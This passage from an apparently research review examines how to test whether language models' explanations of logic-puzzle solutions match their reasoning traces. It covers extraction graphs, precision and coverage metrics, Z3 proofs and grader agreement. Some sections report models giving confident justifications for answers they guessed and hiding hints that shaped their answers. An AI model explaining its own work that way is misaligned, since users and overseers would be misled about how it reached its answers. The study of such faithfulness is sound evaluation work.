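A model can also solve the same puzzle in very different ways, as the two Tents traces from Qwen3 235B showed. The researchers ran the models at temperature 1, which allows a good deal of random variation. A researcher therefore needs to test an explanation against the trace from the same run, because the model could make different moves if asked to solve the puzzle again.

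This benchmark's prompt tells the model to give the final answer "without explanation", so the published experiments contain traces but no explanations to compare with them.

### Having the model write steps for a solver

Extraction would be easier if the model wrote its steps in a form a program could read. *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, released in September 2026, trains models to do this on zebra puzzles and two other kinds of logic problem. The model first translates the clues into formal statements. It then alternates between a sentence of ordinary reasoning and a formal step such as "dog != 2", meaning the dog is not in house 2.

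Z3 checks each formal step against the translated clues and the rules of the puzzle. A step is valid if it is consistent with them and its negation is not. Suppose the clues are that Bob lives where tea is served and that the person in house 2 drinks tea. If Z3 adds "Bob is not in house 2", no arrangement is possible, so "Bob == 2" is valid. A valid step is novel if it doesn't repeat a clue or follow from the rules and earlier steps. Training rewards the model for novel steps and penalizes it for contradictory ones.

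Z3 can check only the steps that the program manages to parse. The researchers report this for three trained versions of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on zebra puzzles:

| Training | Steps parsed, solved puzzles | Parsed steps that were valid | Steps parsed, failed puzzles | Parsed steps that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| No reward for novelty | 92% | 98% | 76% | 82% |
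| No reward for novelty, no penalty for contradiction | 69% | 95% | 61% | 91% |

The validity figures leave out any step that the program couldn't parse. The 95% in the bottom row applies only to the 69% of formal steps that it could parse, so Z3 confirmed about two thirds of the formal steps in puzzles that the model had solved. On one puzzle, this version wrote 144 steps. About half should have been formal, but the program parsed only 34 of them, and 31 of those were valid. The table has no figures for the untrained model, so it doesn't show how well an ordinary model would keep to the format.

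In the top row, 99% of the fully trained model's parsed steps were valid even when it failed the puzzle. Many of these traces were short, with an average of nine steps, and may have stopped before reaching a solution. Another possible cause is that Z3 relies on the model's own translation of the clues. If the model misreads a clue, a step that is false in the original puzzle can still pass the check.

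Requiring a format can also change how well a model solves the puzzles. Before any training, the format lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score on zebra puzzles from 24% to 17%, but raised the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's score from 11% to 32%. The prompt also asks for these steps as part of the answer, so a model that thinks before answering writes them after its trace. The steps therefore seem closer to an explanation than to a record of how the model worked.

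Z3 doesn't check the ordinary sentences. A model could write "Carol owns the fish, so Bob lives in house 2", follow it with "Bob == 2", and pass because the conclusion follows from the clues, even though the stated reason is irrelevant.

The ETH Zurich method has the same weakness, because its puzzle program checks each claim but not whether the claims follow from one another. A stricter test would give a solver only the rules and the premises that the model cited. In the small Tents puzzle, claims 1, 2 and 3 together force the tent to go below the tree. If the model left out claim 3, the solver would find that the tent could also go to the left or right, so the model's reason would be incomplete.

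### Errors that extraction adds

When a language model extracts the moves, some mistakes in the graph will come from the extraction rather than from the trace. To estimate how many, Berdoz and colleagues checked 200 randomly chosen links by hand and found 151 (75.5%) fully correct. They counted a link as wrong if even one premise was missing. Most of the errors were missing premises, and few were invented links.

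For a sample of 200, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. Small error rates also compound, so if errors were independent, only about a quarter of five-link chains would be correct throughout. This compounding matters less for an average over many graphs than for checking whether an explanation reports the model's reasons for a particular move.

The extractor can miss a claim. The reason for a move then disappears from the graph, and an explanation that correctly reports that reason looks invented. The researchers tested consistency by repeating the extraction three times on the same traces. Of the claims found by either of two runs, both runs found 98% for Qwen3, 89% for Kimi K2 and 79% for DeepSeek. With 25 claims per run, 79% means that each run has about three claims that the other lacks. Using six different extracting models barely changed η, but an average can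 stay the same even when the individual claims differ. The researchers don't report comparing the extracted claims with a list made by people, and a consistency test wouldn't reveal a claim that every run misses.

The extractor may also record a supposition as a firm claim. "Suppose there is a tent here" then counts as a false statement if the cell turns out to be empty, even though the model was reasoning properly. Some of the false claims in the correct traces could be mistakes of this sort. The branch numbers should prevent them, but only if the extractor correctly identifies where a supposition begins and ends, which isn't always clear from the trace.

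Even a correctly labelled supposition can mislead. The rules for Tents let the extractor record a supposition as confirmed when no contradiction has appeared. This may accurately record what the model wrote, but it's the same weak argument as "try 4, nothing clashes, keep it". If the guess was right, the graph shows a true claim with a derivation behind it, which someone looking only at the graph could mistake for a proof.

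The extractor may also supply a reason that the model never gave. GPT-5-mini's instructions tell it to treat a claim as derived if any rule can reasonably explain it, and encourage it to use placeholders for missing premises. A placeholder at least shows where the gap is. A trace that contains enough facts for two different arguments is harder to handle. In the Sudoku with the missing 4, the model might note the digits in row 2 and column 3, note the 4s in row 1 and column 1, and then write only "so this is 4". The extractor has to pick one argument, and if it picks the wrong one, an accurate explanation will appear not to match the trace. Each link in the graph comes with the numbers of the sentences that support it, so a person can check the trace to see whether the model gave that reason.

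## How can an explanation be matched to the trace, move by move?

After extracting the moves from a trace and an explanation, a researcher needs to compare the reasons for the moves, their order and any detours. In a puzzle with only one solution, every correct explanation contains the same digits in the same cells, whether the model deduced or guessed them, so matching digits don't show how the model reached them.

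*Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) similarly warns about tests that compare an explanation with a model's behaviour, because a model can behave as its explanation implies and still have reached the answer in another way.

No published study seems to have scored explanations of solved puzzles against the trace from the same run. Berdoz and colleagues collected traces but no explanations, Maiya and colleagues graded explanations without comparing them to traces, and Pacheco and colleagues compared explanations with a solver's proof. The worked example below is therefore only an illustration that combines standard measures with invented numbers.

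### The closest studies

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, compared traces with explanations from the same reply, but not on puzzles. They gave eight small open-weight reasoning models competition maths problems, harmful requests, and questions about opinions and ethics. They looked for replies whose trace and final answer reached the same conclusion but whose explanation didn't fit the reasoning in the trace. GPT-4.1-mini read the question, trace and explanation, and labelled the explanation consistent or inconsistent.

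In one example, Qwen3-0.6B's trace describes its answer as a guess, but its explanation argues confidently for option C. The researchers report that such rationalization was widespread in all the models. But they checked only cases in which a hint or a change of setting had already changed a model's answer, so the rates don't apply to ordinary replies. They also told GPT-4.1-mini in the prompt that a model might guess and then invent a justification, which may have made it more likely to find such cases. And a single label for the whole explanation doesn't show which steps match the trace, so an explanation with one invented reason out of 20 could get the same label as one in which all 20 are invented.

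Other studies check whether one particular fact appears in the trace and in the visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer, across 12 open-weight models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its trace in 55.4% of cases and only in its visible answer in 0.5%, so models left hints out of the visible answer far more often than they added them there. Reasoning steps may be different, since Xiong and colleagues found that models often add reasoning at the answer stage. A score for puzzle explanations should therefore count omissions and additions separately.

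### A puzzle with 26 empty cells

For example, a model might correctly fill the 26 empty cells of a 6×6 Sudoku with 10 starting digits, a typical number for the Boulder puzzles. Its trace gives a reason for each of the 26 digits. Its explanation names all 26 but gives a reason specific to the grid for only 8. For the other 18, it gives no reason or only a phrase such as "by elimination". The researcher compares each of the 8 reasons with the trace's reason for the same cell and finds that 5 match.

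| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Placement match | 26 of 26 digits | 100% |
| Reason precision | 5 of the 8 reasons in the explanation | 62.5% |
| Reason coverage | 5 of the 26 reasons in the trace | 19% |

If E is the set of reasons in the explanation and T the set of reasons in the trace, the last two measures are

precision = |E ∩ T| / |E|

coverage = |E ∩ T| / |T|

Precision measures how reliably the model's stated reasons reflect its trace, and coverage measures how much of the trace's reasoning they include. A researcher needs both, because a model that repeats a single reason from its trace would get full precision but, in this example, only 4% coverage. Even if all 8 stated reasons had matched, coverage couldn't have exceeded 31%.

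The 3 unmatched reasons need checking. The model may have reached those digits by a different argument in the trace, or the extractor may have parsed the trace incorrectly. If the explanation came before the final grid, the model may also have worked out something new while writing the explanation.

Xiong and colleagues test whether reasoning added in the explanation affects the answer. They edit the conclusion of a trace, then compare the answer the model gives after writing an explanation with the one it gives when it has to answer immediately. A puzzle study could make the same comparison with unedited traces. If the model produced the same grid both times, the added reasoning probably did not affect the result.

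### Comparing the order

A common measure for comparing two orders is Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of moves and checks whether both texts put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Suppose the trace has four moves in the order A, B, C, D, and the explanation lists them as B, A, D, C. Of the six pairs of moves, the explanation reverses two (A and B, C and D) and keeps four in order, so tau is (4 − 2) / 6, or about 0.33.

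That score means very little with only four moves. Of the 24 possible orders, 9 score 0.33 or higher, so a random order would score that high 37.5% of the time.

Logic also fixes part of the order. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) defines an explanation as a sequence of steps, each of which may use facts derived in earlier steps. Suppose C and D both depend on A and B. A valid derivation then has to establish A and B before C and D, which accounts for all four pairs that agree. Only the order within A and B and within C and D was free, and the explanation reversed both. Tau for those two pairs alone is −1.

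The researcher must also decide when a move happens. The model may try a 4 early in the trace, abandon it and confirm it thousands of words later. Berdoz and colleagues use the first appearance of each claim to define their solution subgraph. The point where the model commits to the digit seems better for comparing order, because the first mention may be only a guess.

### Choices that change the score

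A researcher has to decide what counts as one move. In easy Sudokus, it is natural to count each digit placed, together with its reason, as a move. In harder ones, the solver must first exclude candidates from several cells. Suppose the trace in the 26-cell example also contained 10 such exclusions, each with a reason, and the explanation mentioned none of them. Counting exclusions as separate moves would lower coverage from 5/26 (19%) to 5/36 (14%).

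Sentences are a poor substitute for moves because a single piece of thinking can run over several of them. For this reason, *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* used a language model to divide its maths traces into steps. Two people then labelled 1,633 of these steps by the kind of thinking involved, and their labels agreed closely with the model's, with kappas of about 0.92. This tested the labels but not the boundaries between steps, which a matching study would depend on heavily. To check the boundaries, one author inspected 50 samples.

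The two texts will also word the same reason differently. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* offers a way to handle this for zebra puzzles by rewriting each clue as a numbered equation. "Directly left of" becomes A + 1 == B, so "the cook lives directly left of the milk drinker" and "milk is one house to the right of the cook" would both become cook + 1 == milk. The paper's instructions also map variants such as "sept" and "september" to one value. But rewriting can change a reason's meaning. The instructions turn "one house between" into A + 2 == B, although the English phrase doesn't specify which house is on the left.

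For Sudoku, *Preference Elicitation* offers a suitable standard form. It writes a step as

E ∧ S ⇒ N

where E is a set of known facts, S a set of the puzzle's rules and N the new fact. The reason is valid if a solver finds that E and S rule out every alternative to N. If the proof needs every one of those facts and rules, the reason is also minimal, with nothing unnecessary in it. A program could then compare two reasons by their facts and rules, whatever their wording.

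The standard form doesn't specify how to compare reasons when a cell has several valid ones. For the missing 4 in the Sudoku from the first section, the argument from the top-left box uses three digits in the grid, and the argument from row 2 and column 3 uses five. They share only the 2 in row 2. A strict comparison counts these as different reasons, while one that gives partial credit for shared facts would score them 1/7. Accepting any valid reason for the cell would count them as a full match, but that only tests whether the explanation is sound.

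If a trace contains both arguments, an explanation that gives either should count as a match. The ETH Zurich method wouldn't handle this well, because it looks for a derivation only once for each distinct claim. If the trace derives the 4 in two different ways, the graph keeps at most one of the reasons.

Abandoned branches also make matching difficult, because explanations usually leave them out. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) describes maths traces in which the model assumes a wrong value, finds an inconsistency and backtracks, whereas the final responses typically present one streamlined argument. Whether such an omission matters depends on what the branch contributed. Suppose a cell could hold a 2 or a 5, and the model tries the 2 and reaches a contradiction. An explanation that omits this attempt omits the model's reason for the 5. But if the model loses track while testing the 2 and later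 finds the 5 by a different argument, leaving out the attempt does little harm.

Existing categories don't separate the failed branches a model relied on from the ones it didn't. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), a framework for AI safety evaluations, uses the term "reasoning abandonment" when an answer fails to address specific considerations raised in the reasoning. On puzzles, a rule like that could flag almost any tidy explanation. A researcher could instead count only the branches that ruled out a digit and whose result the model later used. If a trace has six failed branches and the model used the results of two, an explanation that reports one of those two covers half of the relevant branches.

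Guesses need their own label. Suppose the model guesses the 4 in its trace but derives it from row 2 and column 3 in its explanation. A program that records only logical rules would have no rule for the guess and might drop the cell from the comparison, which would hide one of the mismatches a researcher most wants to find. If 2 of the 3 unmatched reasons in the 26-cell example were given for cells the model had guessed, the researcher should report that separately from the 62.5% precision.

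*Sudoku-Bench* (2025), a set of Sudoku variants for testing models, notes how much human strategies differ from those of programs that search for a solution. An explanation written in the style of a human expert can therefore mislead users about a model that works by trial and error. A user might expect the model to cope with a harder puzzle that needs the technique in the explanation, even though the model never used it.

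### Would another run match just as well?

Even a good match on reasons may mean little, because easy moves leave solvers few options. In the Sudoku from the first section, the starting digits alone rule out all but one value for 10 of the 22 empty cells. Two people working separately, or two runs of a model, would probably give similar reasons for many of those cells.

A model can also write a plausible reason for a move without knowing how anyone found it. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) has a language model do this for Sudoku. The model gets the grid before and after one cell is filled, sometimes with the reason for the previous step, and has to explain why the new digit is the only valid option. These reasons are based on the grids, so if they matched a trace as often as the solving model's own explanation did, that explanation would add no evidence about how the solving model found its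 moves.

A good baseline is the trace from another run on the same puzzle. The researcher has the model solve the puzzle twice and compares the first run's explanation with both traces, using the same matching rules. If the explanation describes what happened in the first run, it should match the first trace better than the second.

Suppose the explanation in the 26-cell example matches 5 of its 8 reasons with its own trace and 4 with the other one. A corrected score is

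(own match − other match) / (1 − other match) = (0.625 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.25

Correcting for how well the wrong trace would have done reduces a precision of 62.5% to a score of 0.25. The evidence is weaker than even that score suggests. If 3 of the reasons appear in both traces, 2 match only the explanation's own trace and 1 matches only the other. A 2-to-1 difference could easily be due to chance, so a real study would need many puzzles.

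Yang and colleagues use a similar correction when they test whether a hint changes a model's answer, but not when they compare traces with explanations. They first measure how often repeated runs disagree without the hint. They subtract this from the disagreement with the hint, then divide by one minus the average disagreement without it.

Part of the agreement between runs may come from how the puzzle is presented. A model that works through the houses from left to right will tend to use the same order each time. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) studies the effect of search order on zebra puzzles with more than one solution. Some of its prompts specify which attribute to decide first, and others shuffle the clues and the lists of values. For a baseline, both runs should use the same layout, so that any agreement it causes affects both comparisons. A third run with shuffled clues would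 then show how much of the agreement depends on the layout.

An honest explanation can also get a corrected score of zero under this baseline. This happens if a model solves a puzzle the same way every time, because its explanation then matches every run's trace equally well. The test works best on puzzles that can reasonably be solved in several ways, and on the cells where the two traces give different reasons. Berdoz and colleagues sampled three traces per Tents puzzle from each model, so some of the data for such a study already exists.

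Extraction errors also lower the scores. If a program extracted reasons from both texts with the 75.5% accuracy of the ETH Zurich links, and the errors were independent, both versions of a reason would be correct only about 57% of the time. The true figure may be higher, since explanations are shorter and tidier than traces, but a precision of 62.5% might still be close to the best the method could give. The researcher could find that limit by extracting the moves from the same trace twice and matching the results.

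### Should an explanation follow the trace at all?

There is a good case that an explanation shouldn't follow the trace move by move. A trace can be long, repetitive and badly ordered, while someone learning Sudoku needs the simplest argument for each digit, preferably with the easy cells first. An explanation that meets those needs may score badly on coverage and order.

*A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems* (Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns, 2020) describes a program that explains solutions to zebra puzzles in steps meant to be as easy as possible for a person to verify and understand. The program scores each step by how hard it is to follow, then looks for a sequence of simple steps. The method doesn't depend on how the underlying solver makes its deductions, so an explanation can be good without describing how the solver reached its answer. The same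 could be true of a language model's explanations.

*Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) distinguishes explanations that serve people from those that describe a model's decision process. It cites evidence that users don't necessarily rank accurate traces higher.

This objection is convincing for coverage and order, because a teacher doesn't have to report every step and can rearrange independent moves. It is weaker for reasons, because some sentences describe how the model solved the puzzle. "Only 4 can go here, because of row 2 and column 3" is about the grid, and it's true however the model found the digit. But "I found the 4 by checking row 2 and column 3" is false if the trace shows a guess, even though it would teach the reader the same technique. A fair test would check only the second kind of sentence against the trace.

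It would also help to know how closely people's explanations match their own solving. The hosts of the YouTube channel *Cracking the Cryptic* describe their deductions aloud as they solve, and *Sudoku-Bench* draws on more than 3,000 of the channel's videos, with moves extracted from them. If the hosts also wrote an explanation of each finished puzzle, a researcher could match it with what they said while solving. Without this comparison, nobody knows whether 5 matching reasons out of 8 is poor or about what a careful person would manage.

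For a model, the wording of the request matters most. Any sound proof answers "Why must this cell be 4?", but "How did you find the 4?" is a question about the trace. A study could ask each question in separate runs and check whether the second produces explanations that match the trace more closely. It should include the question with the puzzle, since the model usually can't access its trace by the next turn. But a model told in advance to explain its solution may solve the puzzle more methodically, so the study would also need runs without that request, to check whether the traces change.

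## What changes when the explanation is checked against a solver's proof?

A researcher can judge whether an explanation is sound without seeing the model's trace. One way is to compare the explanation with a solver's reference proof, which derives the solution, or one move in it, from the rules.

Pacheco and colleagues tried this with Hitori in August 2025. Z3 proved each step, and a language model had to turn the proof into an explanation that a person could follow. Unlike Maiya and colleagues, they didn't ask the model to solve anything.

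### How a resolution proof works

Z3 works with clauses, which are statements joined by "or". Hitori's simpler rules are easy to write this way. If two cells share an edge, at least one of them is unshaded. If two cells in the same row or column hold the same number, at least one of them is shaded.

Resolution combines two clauses that disagree about a statement x:

from (A or x) and (B or not x), infer (A or B)

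The paper explains one 5×5 puzzle in full. In that puzzle, r1c5 (row 1, column 5) is directly above r2c5, and one of the later steps goes like this:

1. r1c5 is unshaded or r2c5 is unshaded, because they share an edge.
2. r1c5 is not unshaded, because an earlier step shaded it.
3. So r2c5 is unshaded.

Here x is "r1c5 is unshaded", A is "r2c5 is unshaded", and B is empty. Logicians call this unit resolution because one of the two clauses contains a single statement. In these proofs, each such step usually settles one more cell, much as a person would when talking through the puzzle.

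For a harder cell, Z3 assumes the opposite of the statement to be proved. It then applies resolution until it reaches a contradiction, which shows that the assumption was wrong.

### Why one proof of the whole grid is unreadable

Z3 can also prove the whole solution at once. The researchers add a clause stating that at least one cell differs from the solution, and Z3 proves that this is impossible. For the 5×5 puzzle, the proof is 82,438 characters long.

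The added clause is part of the trouble. It has 25 alternatives, one for each cell, so it doesn't force any particular cell to change. Z3 therefore has to split the problem into cases, many of them unnecessary.

The rule that all unshaded cells must form one region causes more difficulty. The clauses that express it give every unshaded cell except one a pointer to a neighbouring cell, so that the pointers link all the unshaded cells into a tree. To prove that a shading would cut the region in two, Z3 must show that no arrangement of pointers could work, whereas a person can usually see the break by looking at the grid.

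### Proof staging

Pacheco and colleagues' solution, proof staging, explains one cell at a time and starts with the easiest:

1. For each unexplained cell, the program supposes the opposite of its true value and looks for a contradiction, leaving out the full connection rule.
2. Of the cells where it finds one, it picks the cell with the shortest proof and sends that proof to the language model.
3. It adds the explained cell to the known facts, which may shorten the remaining proofs, and repeats the process.

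The program does keep one simple consequence of the connection rule, that every cell needs at least one unshaded neighbour. If no remaining cell has a proof of this kind, the program instead shows a picture of everything that would follow from the wrong shading, so the user can see the unshaded cells split into separate groups. Sometimes the picture first shows a cell that must stay unshaded to keep the unshaded region connected, and the contradiction follows from that.

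These two methods were enough for all 107 puzzles in the collection. The table compares proof lengths, in characters, for four of the harder puzzles. The combined lengths for the first three are the published average multiplied by the number of cells explained in text.

| Grid | One proof of the whole solution | Single-cell proofs combined | Longest single-cell proof | Cells explained by picture |
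|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 (the example) | 82,438 | about 3,200 | 518 | 5 |
| 5×5 (another) | 7,442 | about 4,900 | 777 | 1 |
| 8×4 | 3,834 | about 5,600 | 518 | 0 |
| 25×25 | 4,091,665 | 63,121 | 188 | 7 |

The researchers report that the single proof for the example puzzle is more than 25 times as long as the separate proofs combined. But that total leaves out the five cells explained by pictures, which are what make the single proof so long. On the 8×4 grid, which needed no pictures, staging made the text longer. Staging does reliably provide small pieces, each about one cell.

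### Checking one explanation line by line

The example puzzle shows how a reference proof can expose a mistake. To prove that r1c2 is unshaded, Z3 supposes that it is shaded. Pacheco and colleagues print the proof beside an explanation by ChatGPT-4o:

| Cell, and what determines it | Z3's proof | ChatGPT-4o's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| r1c3, next to r1c2 | Unshaded | Unshaded |
| r1c5, same number as r1c3 | Shaded | Shaded |
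| r2c2, directly below r1c2 | Unshaded | Unshaded |
| r2c5, same number as r2c2 | Shaded | First unshaded, then shaded |

The proof ends there, because r1c5 and r2c5 share an edge and can't both be shaded. ChatGPT-4o reaches the same contradiction through faulty reasoning. It correctly notes that r2c2 and r2c5 hold the same number, so one of them must be shaded. It then writes, "Since r1c5 is already shaded, r2c5 must remain unshaded," but concludes in the next line that both cells are shaded.

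A charitable reader could repair the argument. If r1c2 were shaded, r2c5 would have to be unshaded because of r1c5 and shaded because r2c2 is unshaded, which is a contradiction. But ChatGPT-4o never gives the second half of this argument, although it had already established that r2c2 is unshaded.

Checking the explanation against the finished grid would give the wrong result here. In the solution, r2c5 is unshaded, so the misplaced sentence would pass. The argument needs the claim that r2c5 is shaded, but the check would reject it because it holds only under the assumption that r1c2 is shaded.

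A solver that checked whether each claim followed from the rules and the supposition would miss the mistake too. The supposition contradicts the rules, and anything follows from a contradiction, so the solver would accept both claims about r2c5. Comparing the explanation's steps with those in Z3's proof does catch the mistake, because the proof uses r2c2 to derive that r2c5 is shaded, and the explanation has no such step.

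The paper prints this explanation without comment in an appendix meant to illustrate the method's potential. For the next cell, r2c3, whose proof is almost the same, ChatGPT-4o does derive both shaded cells properly before pointing out that they touch.

A reference proof can also reveal a missing reason. An example in the appendix uses Futoshiki, a puzzle where you fill a grid with numbers that obey inequality signs between cells. The task is to explain why r3c1 is 2 in a 4×4 grid. According to the model's explanation, if r3c1 were 3, both r3c2 and r3c3 would have to be 4. Z3's argument about r3c3 depends on r4c3, the cell below it, which is missing from the model's explanation. The explanation does include r2c1, but doesn't use it.

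The same explanation says two digits were "given" when the solver had to work them out. Z3 treats the results of earlier steps as established facts, so the proof wouldn't reveal this mistake, and finding it requires the starting grid.

### When a different argument is also sound

An explanation can differ from the reference proof without being wrong. For r5c4, Z3's proof assumes that the cell is shaded and derives that r1c5 and r2c5 would both have to be unshaded, although they hold the same number. The model applies the same rules to the same cells in a different order and ends by showing that r1c4 would have no unshaded neighbour. Both arguments are sound. Comparing them strictly step by step would count the model's ending as an error, while comparing the facts and rules they use would show a complete match.

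Two explanations for the same cell can even rely on different facts. Z3's proof for r4c2 needs several steps about the neighbours of other cells. Pacheco and colleagues note that one could instead show that shading r4c2 separates the left and right sides of the grid. Their program doesn't give that argument because it uses a text proof whenever it can find one.

*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* points out that a puzzle offers many possible steps, which use different rules and lead to different deductions. An explanation that doesn't match a reference proof may therefore still be sound, so a researcher has to check its reasoning separately.

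### How people rated the explanations

Pacheco and colleagues used DeepSeek R1 for their rating study. They sampled five steps from each of 55 Hitori puzzles, 275 in total. For each step, they gave R1 the proof, the meaning of its clauses, the state of the grid and three worked examples. They also told R1 whether the cell was shaded or unshaded, so it only had to supply the reason.

The team divided the steps into "trivial" ones, typically from the start of a solution, and "complex" ones from near the end. It also compared a prompt that listed every cell settled so far with one that listed only the cells relevant to the step.

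Two annotators scored each explanation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on six criteria:

- Correctness: the explanation is correct.
- Relevance: it uses only facts necessary to understand the step.
- Completeness: it covers all the clauses needed for a good explanation.
- Falsities: it contains untrue statements, so a low score is better.
- Clarity: it is clear and helps the reader understand the proof.
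- Conciseness: it is reasonably short.

| Steps | Cells listed | Correctness | Relevance | Completeness | Falsities | Clarity | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | All settled | 2.96 | 4.02 | 4.24 | 2.52 | 4.24 | 3.82 |
| Trivial | Relevant only | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.94 | 2.40 | 4.30 | 4.22 |
| Complex | All settled | 4.48 | 4.74 | 4.44 | 1.42 | 4.34 | 3.12 |
| Complex | Relevant only | 4.40 | 4.40 | 4.52 | 1.64 | 4.34 | 3.28 |

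Surprisingly, R1 did worse on trivial steps than on complex ones. Its correctness ratings averaged close to 3, the neutral point, on trivial steps and almost 4.5 on complex steps. The annotators also agreed less about the correctness of trivial steps, with a weighted kappa of 0.42 compared with 0.6 for complex steps.

The sample behind these averages may be smaller than 275. The appendix gives a separate average for each annotator, type of step and version of the prompt, and every one is a multiple of 0.04, as an average of 25 ratings would be. If each average does come from 25 ratings, the annotators rated about 100 explanations in total. There is also a small discrepancy between the appendix and the main results. For trivial steps with only the relevant cells listed, the annotators' averages for correctness in the appendix are 2.76 and 3.72, which gives 3.24, but the main results report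 3.34.

### Why did the trivial steps score worse?

Pacheco and colleagues found that R1's wording for trivial steps was often imprecise, and that the annotators differed in how much imprecision they would accept. They suggest that a very short proof, with few earlier steps to refer to, leads the model to "overthink" and invent something false. They also say the worked examples in the prompt resembled the complex steps more than the trivial ones.

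The 5×5 example offers some support for this account. A longer proof gives the model more of the argument to copy, but the entire printed proof that r1c4 is unshaded is the variable for that cell. The proof doesn't spell out the sandwich pattern that explains why, so the model has to construct the argument itself. For this step, ChatGPT-4o wrote that shading the middle cell "would allow" its neighbours to stay unshaded.

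The "complex" steps may also have been easier than the name suggests. In the example puzzle, r1c2 comes early and needs five clauses, but later cells such as r2c4 and r5c1 need only one rule because the surrounding cells are already known. All three examples in the printed prompt are of this simple kind. If many of the complex steps were too, R1 had already seen similar examples in the prompt.

R1's explanations of trivial steps may also have scored lower on correctness because the annotators who rated them were stricter. One pair of annotators rated the trivial steps and another pair rated the complex ones. Both annotators in the first pair gave lower correctness scores than either annotator in the second, but without a set of explanations rated by both pairs, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the steps.

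The prompt contains an error that might have affected the results. One of its worked examples describes three neighbours of a cell as unshaded before the step, but the proof and the sample explanation treat them as shaded. The paper doesn't discuss this.

Listing only the relevant cells seemed to help slightly on trivial steps, raising correctness from 2.96 to 3.34. But kappa, which measures agreement between raters, was only 0.27 for those steps, down from 0.55 when the prompt listed every settled cell. With so little agreement and perhaps 25 explanations in each group, the improvement could easily be noise.

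### When "incorrect" also means "irrelevant"

The relevance scores for trivial steps look good, averaging about 4. That average hides a sharp disagreement, which shows up when each annotator's scores are separated:

| | Trivial, first annotator | Trivial, second annotator | Complex, first annotator | Complex, second annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.60 | 3.56 | 4.52 | 4.36 |
| Relevance | 3.00 | 4.88 | 4.92 | 4.28 |
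| Falsities | 3.40 | 1.68 | 1.56 | 1.60 |
| Conciseness | 3.84 | 4.28 | 4.56 | 1.96 |

On trivial steps, the second annotator rated almost everything relevant, even in explanations with mistakes. The first scored relevance nearly two points lower. According to the researchers, one annotator assumed that no statement in an incorrect explanation could help establish the conclusion. A low relevance score from that annotator may mean only that the explanation was wrong.

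The wording of the criterion encourages this, because it requires an explanation to use only necessary "facts", and a false statement isn't a fact. For example, R1 might explain why r2c5 is unshaded by falsely stating that r1c5, the cell above, is also unshaded. One annotator could reasonably call that statement irrelevant, while another could call it a relevant mistake because it concerns the right cell.

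A program could list the clauses in the reference proof and check whether the explanation refers to each one and whether it adds any others. This would be a cleaner test, but the researchers didn't try it. ChatGPT-4o's explanation of r1c2 refers to all five clauses in Z3's proof and adds none, so it would get full marks for relevance even though its reasoning breaks down. Its use of r2c1 in the Futoshiki example would lose marks whether or not its statement about r2c1 was true.

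Conciseness on complex steps has a similar problem. The researchers mention it as the one weak result, with averages of 3.12 and 3.28, but one annotator found the explanations concise (an average of 4.56) and the other didn't (1.96).

### Did the proof help?

The study can't show how much the proofs improved R1's explanations, because R1 was always given a proof. The researchers could have asked it to explain the same steps from the grid alone and had the same people rate both sets without knowing which was which. They report that the model in the Futoshiki example could probably have solved the puzzle without Z3 but couldn't explain the solution satisfactorily by itself, though they give no ratings for that comparison.

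These ratings are not directly comparable with the much poorer ones in the Boulder group's Sudoku survey, because the model, puzzle, scale and task were all different. R1 was given the reason for one cell and had to explain it, while o1-preview had to explain an entire grid that it had filled in itself, sometimes wrongly.

The ratings also don't show whether the explanations suit people learning the puzzle. The annotators were the researchers themselves, and proof staging rests on the assumption that a shorter proof is easier to follow. *Evaluating SAT Solver Metrics as Predictors of Human-Perceived Nonogram Difficulty* (2026) reports a small study in which people solved Nonograms, puzzles where numbers beside the grid show which cells to fill. Measures taken from a solver mostly didn't match how people experienced and solved the puzzles. The result may not apply to the length of Hitori proofs,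 but it means the assumption needs testing with people.

*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* asks users to choose between explanations and uses their choices to learn what they prefer. In tests on Sudoku and zebra puzzles, including one with real users, its method of choosing which explanations to compare led to better explanations than the standard method.

Pacheco and colleagues said that their system was incomplete and that human studies were forthcoming, but none seems to have appeared by October 2026. Pauk and Pacheco's later paper, *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2026), also combines language models with formal inference, but it isn't about explaining puzzles. Other researchers have continued the work on proofs. In *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (2026), Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues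 convert a solver's proof into a sequence of small steps and remove what isn't needed. They report that this is much faster than earlier methods and gives explanations of similar quality.

### A sound explanation of someone else's moves

In the Hitori study, Z3 solved the puzzles, so R1 had no solving moves of its own to report. R1 presumably wrote a trace while working out what each proof meant, but the researchers didn't analyse it.

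Even if R1 had solved the grid itself, a line-by-line match with Z3's proof would show only that R1's explanation was sound. Z3 would have produced the same proof whether R1 had deduced the cell, guessed it or copied the solution.

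## How reliable are the graders of explanations?

Two people can grade the same explanation very differently, as the Hitori annotators did. Most of what researchers know about how sound puzzle explanations are comes from ratings like theirs. Language models, known in this role as LLM judges, now do some of the grading too.

Researchers can test graders by checking whether they agree with each other, which requires only a second grader, or whether they are right, which requires an independent standard. The Sudoku and Hitori studies report only agreement, but two graders can agree and both be wrong.

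### Computing weighted kappa

Suppose two people read the same 20 explanations and answer Yes, Maybe or No when asked whether each one justifies the solution. These invented results show how often each combination occurred:

| First grader | Second: Yes | Second: Maybe | Second: No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Maybe | 1 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| No | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
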